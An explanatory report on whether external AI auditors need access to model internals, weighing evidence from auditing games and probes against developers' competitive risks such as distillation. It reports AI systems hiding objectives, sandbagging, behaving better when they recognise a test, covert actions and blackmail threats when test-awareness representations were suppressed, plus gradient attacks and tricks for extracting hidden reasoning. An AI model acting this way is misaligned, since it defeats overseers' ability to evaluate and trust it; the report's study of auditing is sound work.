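# Access to Proprietary AI Model Internals in Audits: Competitive Risk and the Concentration of Interpretability Expertise

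## What do AI auditors need to see, and what do developers keep secret?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, or of the practices of the company that trains and owns it, by a person or body outside that company. The company is called the developer, and the outsider is called the auditor or external evaluator. A frontier developer is one whose models are among the most capable in existence. In most audits so far, auditors have sent the model requests and studied its replies. Increasingly, they also want to examine the model's internals, meaning everything inside it that an ordinary user does not see. This is difficult because developers treat much of what is inside as a trade secret, and few people outside the leading AI companies have the skill, tools and computing power to make sense of it.

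Auditors who test for deception may need data that developers keep secret. Apollo Research, which specialises in these tests, checks whether a model is lying or withholding information. Replies alone are weak evidence, because recent models can often recognise a test and may behave better during one. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with the auditing organisation AVERI, therefore argues for giving evaluators a model's intermediate activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. These may contain signs of deception that don't appear in the reply.

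A developer has reason to hesitate over giving auditors access, because a rival might learn how it built its model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who serve several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and Apollo says it works with all the frontier developers. Apollo suggests that isolated environments could protect the secrets, but leaves the technical details to future research. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the wider dispute as an unresolved tug-of-war in which auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing trade secrecy and privacy.

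### From text to the next word

What an auditor could ask for depends on how a language model works. The model takes in text, such as "The capital of France is", and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To do this, it converts each token in the text into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses multiplication and addition to combine these lists with its own stored numbers, producing new lists for the next layer.

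A model's weights are the numbers it stores. They are set during training and stay the same whatever the user types, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. A thief who copies the weights and the code can run the model, and so has the product. Activations are the lists of numbers that pass through the model as it processes an input. They differ with every input and disappear after the computation unless someone records them.

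The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and 1 for "a", the probability of "Paris" would be e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹), or 93.6%, and the others would be 4.7% and 1.7%. Auditors often work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. The program uses a sampling rule to pick one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

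Gradients come from running the model's calculation backwards. During training, the developer's software compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then works out how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. These rates of change are the gradients, and the software uses them to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An auditor can use the same mathematics on a finished model, keeping the weights fixed, to find which small change to the input would do most to bring out a forbidden answer. This finds weaknesses far faster than guessing at prompts.

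Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is ordinary output, produced one token at a time, and not internal like activations, but developers often hide it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason this way, and the company chose not to show users the raw chains. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's reasons, which included "competitive advantage". He took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning, a form of copying known as distillation.

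### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access in terms taken from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible words or some of the activations. White-box access is full access, which lets the auditor read the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). The paper also describes de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights.

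"Outside-the-box" access is access to information about a model, which covers the training data, source code, documentation, training settings and results of the developer's own tests. White-box access can't replace it, because an auditor who had every weight still could not simply read from them which texts the developer had filtered out of the training data, or which alarming test result it had left out of a report.

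In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine much more than the model, including incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, interviews with staff, and accounts of how the company used its computing power, which could reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. They accept that much of this material is legitimately confidential. Trade-secret protection limits what a company can share widely, privacy law blocks access to some datasets, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. They want auditors to examine such material in private and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

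Developers publish little of this information themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual index that scores developers out of 100, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. That year's index used new indicators and included new companies, which may explain part of the fall. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and what happens once people use their models. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, lists Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

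Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time to work into three access levels. Among the terms they use, a checkpoint is a version of the model saved partway through training, and a helpful-only version is one that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Safety filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model, and scaffolding is the software that lets a model act as an agent, for instance by using tools.

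| | AL1: black-box, minimal information | AL2 adds: grey-box, substantial information | AL3 adds: white-box, comprehensive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries; checkpoints; helpful-only version; raw chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data; choice of sampling rule; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with the auditor's own loss; full access to the filters |
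| Training data | Topics and sources excluded; dual-use topics included; intended behaviour; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents; how the developer selected the data and what safety precautions it took |
| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data connections; sampling settings | Design of the scaffolding |
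| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safety measures | List of measures; design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

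Apollo's request falls under AL3, the only level that includes full activations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers but called AL3 experimental, because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Some auditors were getting less than even AL1 provides. For example, two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

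Researchers disagree about what grey-box and white-box access include. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, and reserve white-box for auditors who can also redefine the loss. If an audit report mentions only "grey-box access", readers therefore can't tell whether the auditor could fine-tune the model.

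### Reading the numbers

Activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internals represent and how they produce its behaviour, and one of its simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a single property from the activations. To build a lie detector, an auditor collects replies already known to be honest or false and records the activations behind each. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a separate weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until lies score high and honest replies score low, and the auditor then tests the probe on replies left out of training. Goyal and colleagues trained slightly more elaborate probes on four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), using between 100 and 3,000 queries for each. They gave the probes the reply text, then word probabilities,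 then one hidden layer after another, to measure what each step added. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies probes to sabotage and unspoken deception, but notes that earlier comparisons with monitors that read only text had mixed results. A probe can detect only what it was trained to find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes also pick up correlations, so a supposed lie detector may be responding to something that merely accompanied the lies in its training examples.

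A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such a list of properties in advance. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a network can represent more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, so one number may play a part in several unrelated concepts. The autoencoder is a second, two-layer network meant to separate them. Its first layer expands the activations into a much longer list, and training pushes most entries in that list to zero for any given input. Its second layer rebuilds the original activations from the few entries that remain. If this works, each entry stands for one recognisable feature, which a person can label by looking at the texts that activate it. The rebuilt activations are far from perfect. When researchers replaced GPT-4's own activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing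 power. The method also takes a lot of computing power, since the autoencoder for a layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself.

### Competitive risk and concentrated expertise

The position paper *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), also known as *Interpretability as Alignment*, connects these tools to private governance, its term for audits, certification, insurance and procurement. These can all pressure a developer without a new law. An insurer can decline to cover a model that nobody has examined, and a hospital can buy only from developers who admit auditors. These measures depend on someone being able to check the developer's claims.

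Sengupta and colleagues want that check to be based on evidence from inside the model, because explanations produced after the fact can mislead. They cite an experiment in which researchers built a model that based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race, then manipulated a popular explanation tool so that it attributed those decisions to something harmless such as age. A company could do the same. Sengupta and colleagues prefer causal tests such as activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

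They see two dangers in relying on internals. Exposing them can reveal proprietary information and put the developer at a competitive disadvantage. The work also takes a great deal of computing power and expert labour, so expertise may concentrate in well-resourced organisations, which would limit who can use private oversight. These dangers make each other worse, because many of the people who can interpret a frontier model's internals work for frontier developers, and a developer would be very reluctant to let an expert on loan from a competitor examine its model's activations.

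Their remedies deal mostly with the shortage of expertise. They call for investment in automating the analysis, for common benchmarks, and for open repositories of annotated circuits, which are maps of the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They plan to release a toolkit that would standardise the causal tests and produce records an auditor could use. Two of the three list AryaXAI, a company that shares its name with the paper's laboratory, as their only affiliation, so they have a stake in what they propose. They also want developers to design models that are easier to inspect, and they want rules such as the European Union's AI Act to require documentation of internals and outside interpretability assessments for high-risk uses.

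Such requirements would give developers a reason to share access to their models, but would not make sharing it any safer. The tools also need further development. In 2025, Sengupta and colleagues judged that the causal methods were not yet feasible on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The open repositories may lack contributors too, since a developer worried about its rivals is unlikely to contribute a map of its best model. Newcomers would then have to learn on open-weight models, and their skills might not carry over to proprietary ones.

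## What can internals reveal that outputs do not?

The case for white-box audits comes largely from Casper and colleagues, writing in early 2024. At that time, the voluntary outside audits of leading models that they knew of had relied on black-box access and a few documents. Their main argument is that one harmful reply proves a model has a fault, but no number of good replies can prove it has none, because nobody can try every input. An auditor who understood the computation inside the model could, in principle, predict its behaviour on whole classes of untried inputs.

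Suppose an auditor suspects that a model tells conservative users one thing and liberal users another. With only the model's replies, the auditor can just look for examples. With access to activations, the auditor can also train probes to detect the user's politics from them. If every probe fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, which it would need to do in order to pander. But in practice the probes may seldom all fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports reading traits such as a user's gender or occupation from a model's activations when the conversation contained clues to them. A successful probe leaves the question open, because a model that has inferred a user's politics may or may not pander.

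Casper and colleagues also expected white-box auditors to find more faults. White-box attackers can use gradients directly, while black-box attackers have to estimate them from many replies. Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training hid but did not remove. But some of their evidence shows that outsiders can find faults without white-box access. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who ran a white-box attack on an open-weight model and then tried the result on the closed models.

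The paper surveys techniques, and much of its evidence about attacks comes from image classifiers. It doesn't report any experiment comparing auditors who could see inside a language model with auditors who couldn't. Researchers have since run several. In most of them, they plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic ran the best-known of these contests in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's replies during training to teach it to give replies people prefer. Reward models sometimes give high scores to odd habits. One example, reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, is departing from the usual way of writing names in Python code. The researchers then trained the model to conceal its objective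 when questioned. The whole project took several months.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model requests and did not find it.

The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the result may not be due to white-box access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the data. The game therefore supports outside-the-box access at least as strongly as white-box access, and it doesn't show how a team with the weights but no data would have done.

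Anthropic later had AI agents replay the game, which gives better evidence because researchers can run an agent from scratch as many times as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the goal. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool, began to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing the model. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so their success rates may be too high. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that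 a person would not, which makes them an imperfect guide to what human auditors need.

Outside auditors seldom see training data, so it matters whether internals can make up for its absence. The best evidence that they can comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained pairs of models called natural language autoencoders. The first model turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accuracy. Agents that used these texts to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than agents without them, and could succeed without the model's training data. An outsider would need much more than recorded activations to repeat this, because both models in the pair start as copies of the model under audit. Outsiders can at least practise on a substitute for the model in the 2025 auditing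 game, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research argues for deeper access because some models behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo and OpenAI tested this on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by measuring how often it took covert actions, meaning misbehaviour that it concealed. When they removed the passages of reasoning in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both changes are good evidence that the thought of a test improved o3's behaviour. An auditor who had only counted covert actions would have underestimated how often o3 takes them when it doesn't suspect a test.

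Apollo presents this experiment as an argument for white-box access, but it did not require reading activations. The researchers needed only to see and edit o3's raw chain of thought, which a developer could allow without exposing activations or weights.

Auditors need activations to detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't write this down. Using probes and a tool that describes activations in words, Anthropic found unwritten signs of test awareness 6.5% of the time in Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models. The model put its awareness into words only 0.8% of the time. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 were similar. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, awareness measured with natural language autoencoders exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while stated awareness was close to zero in most of them. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned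 to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, but the text produced from its activations described a scenario constructed to manipulate it.

These percentages depend on the tools being accurate. Training rewards a natural language autoencoder for reconstructing activations, but does not directly reward truthful descriptions. Even an accurate description shows only that the idea of a test was present in the model, and that idea may not have affected its behavior.

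Researchers can check for an effect by suppressing the idea and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reported another case, from an Anthropic study of July 2026, in *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*. Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies had never included blackmail in a scenario much like the one above, but representations of "fake" and "fictional" were active inside the model before it began to answer. When researchers suppressed those representations, it sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Suppression can disturb a model in other ways, though, so this kind of result is convincing only if suppressing unrelated representations does not also produce blackmail.

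In all these cases the developer ran the experiment or took part in it. Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same, and proposes access parity, meaning that if a developer's own evaluators relied on some kind of access, outside evaluators should get functionally equivalent access. The developer could refuse only if it showed that outsiders don't need the access, or that an alternative would let them test for loss of control equally well. For example, a developer that suppresses test awareness in its own safety tests would have to offer outsiders a version of the model with the same adjustment. Under parity alone, a developer that never examined its model's internals would not have to give outsiders access to them. Apollo also asks for a fixed minimum, which includes the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations.

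### How much access, and what can replace it

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model helps an auditor compared with more data and more computing power. They trained probes to carry out three audit tasks, varying access, data and computing power together. Access widened step by step from the model's output alone to its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of parameters (weights) in the probe. For each combination, they ran the probe 64 times and kept the best result. They then drew curves through the combinations that did equally well. Where a curve runs from high access and little data to low access and plentiful data, an auditor can trade one for the other.

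Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap. If a classifier f answers yes (1) or no (0) about members of two groups, the gap is

Δ = | average of f over group 1 − average of f over group 0 |.

A classifier that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. In the second task, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers made this hard by picking a similar input for which the model was about equally confident of the opposite answer. The third task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie.

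They scored the probes by AUROC for the last two tasks. In lie detection, this is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
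| Data | Between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate | At most 1,400 queries to each model | Between 100 and 3,000 queries to each model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises by 0.08 with the raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the last hidden layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer |
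| Effect of more data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little beyond the smallest probes | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 queries |

An auditor with enough outputs can measure the fairness gap without internals, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Outputs alone were not enough to detect swapped responses, because a bare yes or no looks the same whichever input produced it. Without internals, the probes stayed at 0.5 however much data or computing power they had. Access to the layer nearest the input helped with this task, probably because that layer retained details of the input that later layers had lost.

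In lie detection, access to hidden layers and additional transcripts could partly substitute for each other. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90. They reached 0.92 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 transcripts. So an auditor without access to hidden layers can recover most of the difference by collecting thirty times as much data. The amount of data needed to replace a layer varied between models. On Mistral's model, extra data could fully make up for the missing layers. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.78 on that model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model could be wrong for another.

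The first two results come from very small models. Each classifier took five inputs and had fewer than 900 weights, so the largest fairness probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it audited. No auditor will have that advantage over a frontier model. The researchers also trained the probes on more than 1,000 similar classifiers for which they knew the right answer, while a real auditor gets one model and has no known answers to train on. A hundred queries cover much of a five-input classifier's possible behavior but almost none of a language model's. If a chatbot treats two groups differently only in rare conversations, outputs may be a much poorer guide than the fairness task suggests.

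The lie-detection task used real language models but was narrow. The models judged simple statements true or false, and a system prompt told them whether to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried their probes on other kinds of lies, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful intentions, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind it was close to chance. More training data often made the probes worse at detecting these other lies, and more access did the same for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, because nobody has examples of the lies that matter most.

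Internals may still be most useful when a model confidently gives false answers. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model, after instructing it to conceal information. One detector used only the probabilities of the model's output words, and another used its activations. As the model gave its false answers more confidently, the first detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the second stayed near 0.95. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) illustrates why this can happen with a model that refused to reveal a secret, the user's gender, while its internals strongly indicated "female".

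### When questioning works as well

The largest comparison of auditing tools so far favours black-box methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

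With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools gave it new ways to prompt the model, with a second AI writing many varied prompts for it. One had the model continue raw text with no chat format (58.0%), one had the model write the user's next message (53.2%), and one supplied the opening words of the model's reply (51.6%). None of the white-box tools helped the agent find one behaviour, which was to give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. When the agent had the models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. These ways of prompting reveal no internals, but public chat services seldom allow them, so a developer still has to grant access.

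White-box tools helped the agent with the easiest models, raising its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word predictions, gave little benefit. Steering the model towards honesty by adding to its activations cut the success rate to 22.3%, because models then often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued these false confessions.

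Part of the trouble was how the agent used the tools. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Anthropic describes a similar difficulty in its own work, where even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. A better investigator might do more with the same evidence, but it would also improve black-box audits. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Haiku 4.5 to investigate models through conversation until it matched the much larger Opus 4.6.

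A second benchmark explains when looking inside should help. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out that a white-box tool can seem useful when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking. They express this as a limit on the gain in accuracy. Let D be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation of itself, W the output of the interpretability tool, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Then

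gain from W ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information W carries about Y beyond what D, V and X provide. If it is zero, the tool can't help even a perfect auditor. If it is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the best possible gain is √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

The researchers trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to follow secret rules, such as violating a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. To vary what an auditor could learn by asking, they trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and some without any explanation. AI auditors saw ten decisions by each model, with or without one extra source of evidence, and predicted the rest. The table gives the percentage they predicted correctly.

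| Evidence besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (a refinement of gradients) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it told the truth, but when it lied, asking was slightly worse than having no extra evidence. Gradient-based methods helped in all three conditions. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how features inside a model influence one another, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that this was likely because gradients tracked which facts affected the decision, while most other tools mainly registered which facts were in the input. Sparse autoencoder scores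 predicted whether a fact mattered no better than chance. The problem seems to go beyond clumsy use of the tools, since an AI research agent spent about 25 hours and 78 experiments looking for improvements and beat relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

Both benchmarks use planted faults, which may leave different traces from behaviours that arise during ordinary training. Narrow fine-tuning changes only a small and fairly readable part of a model, so planted faults may be easier to find with white-box tools than natural ones. *Pando* also used a very small model and artificial rules. But if most interpretability tools add nothing under these favourable conditions, auditors have little reason, without further evidence, to expect them to do better on a frontier model.

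Questioning can also expose behaviour that a developer trained into a released product. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested models that censor certain subjects. DeepSeek-R1 scored 15 for honesty when asked directly and 77 with few-shot prompting, which puts several worked examples before the question. MiniMax-M2.5 improved from 27 to 75, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved only from 27 to 51. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits of models with planted biases succeeded more often when the models mentioned those biases more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A model that never mentions its bias is therefore the hardest to audit by questioning, and *Pando* suggests that gradients would help in that case.

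### Hidden abilities

Auditors also want to know what a model can do, but a model may sandbag, or deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the British government's AI Security Institute and two partners ran to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 working hours to find those two using transcripts, prompting and probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three that were not sandbagging and missing one of the two that were.

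The probes worked better than reading transcripts, and they detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But they also raised false alarms on models that weren't sandbagging and had only been given harmless quirks by the red team, and the blue team found the probes' results hard to trust. Sparse autoencoders showed some promise when both teams tried them after the contest, but by then the teams knew which models were sandbagging.

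In a second round, the blue team could also fine-tune the models, and it classified two out of five correctly, which is still worse than chance. Fine-tuning was much better at recovering hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct worked answer restored every sandbagging model to full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. With five models and one blue team, the contest is too small to give reliable error rates.

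A later study tested whether this still works when the auditors are weaker than the model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*, researchers trained an open-weight OpenAI model to give plausible wrong answers in mathematics, science and programming. Other researchers then retrained it, first on a weaker model's answers and then with rewards based on that weaker model's judgement. This recovered 88% to 99% of its full performance, even though the team that had trained it to underperform knew the method and had prepared for it. Rewards alone almost always failed, because the stronger model learned to fool the weaker one. An auditor could do this through a service that accepts training data and returns a fine-tuned model, without seeing the model's activations or weights.

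### Which questions need internals

To measure a model's outputs, such as how often it makes errors, refuses requests or treats two groups differently, an auditor first needs more queries. Rare failures are an exception, because gradients can find inputs that random testing would miss. To learn whether a model has a dangerous ability, an auditor needs to fine-tune it and test a version without safety training or filters. On current evidence, reading activations adds little to these tests.

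An auditor looking for a hidden objective should begin with training data and flexible prompting. Both have a better record than sparse autoencoders, and prompting exposes less of what the developer wants to protect. Internals are worth requesting when the model doesn't explain its behaviour or the auditor has reason to doubt its explanation. In that case, the evidence is strongest for using gradients, but a lead from any tool can be worth following if the auditor can confirm it by testing the model.

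Two questions do seem to require access to internals. The first is whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. To answer this, an auditor has to alter the activations as well as read them, because reading alone can't show that the recognition affected the behaviour. The second is whether the developer passed on the model's real response, which the auditor can't tell from the answer alone. The evidence on this second question comes from tiny classifiers. A developer willing to swap a response might also forge the activations, so the auditor would have to check them for consistency across many queries.

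Casper and colleagues had hoped that internals could provide evidence that a fault is absent, but none of these experiments achieved that. The experiments tested whether auditors could find faults that researchers had planted, or tell faulty models from sound ones. In the first round of the sandbagging contest, the auditors failed to clear any of the models that were not sandbagging. For now, an auditor who looks inside a model and finds nothing can report which tools were used and what faults those tools have caught before, but can't certify that the model is safe.

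## What could a rival learn from what an auditor sees?

A developer that admits an auditor risks three kinds of loss. Someone could steal the weights and have the finished model. They could use what an interface returns to reconstruct part of the model or imitate its abilities. Or they could learn how the developer built the model and build another the same way.

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, writes in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes. Anyone who steals them gets a model that took a world-class team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to create, and can then modify it. But a training method may fit in a single sentence, which a researcher can remember and take to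 a new employer without copying anything.

Weight theft would do the most damage, but an audit doesn't have to make it much more likely. The auditing techniques described so far require someone to run computations on the weights, but the auditor doesn't need a copy. The other two losses are harder to prevent because they can come from what an auditor asks to see.

### Replies and written reasoning

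A rival can use a model's replies to copy its abilities without learning its design. In distillation, a company sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the replies, and trains its own "student" model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. A rival that does this gets cheap training data, but not the weights. Toner points out that distillation can be only one part of a longer training process.

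In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that OpenAI sent Congress a similar warning that month. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies.

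| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Several of these campaigns tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Alibaba's requests each included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature meant to protect the reasoning, in which Claude's interface returned a coded reference instead of the raw text. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that such reasoning is especially valuable for training because it can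 contain information that the final answer leaves out.

Sources disagree about how much this helped the Chinese companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of those companies' strategy. The advisory is imprecise in places. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after the first versions of both, so the list must partly refer to later versions. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept up, and that public information didn't show how much it contributed. China rejects the allegations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation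 attacks* (2026). The evidence that rivals collect replies on a huge scale is much stronger than the evidence about what they gain.

An auditor who sees only ordinary replies adds almost nothing to this risk. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its trainers can obtain. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The lie-detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues used at most 3,000 queries per model, which Alibaba would have sent in about a minute and a half at that rate. A rival can also buy replies. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

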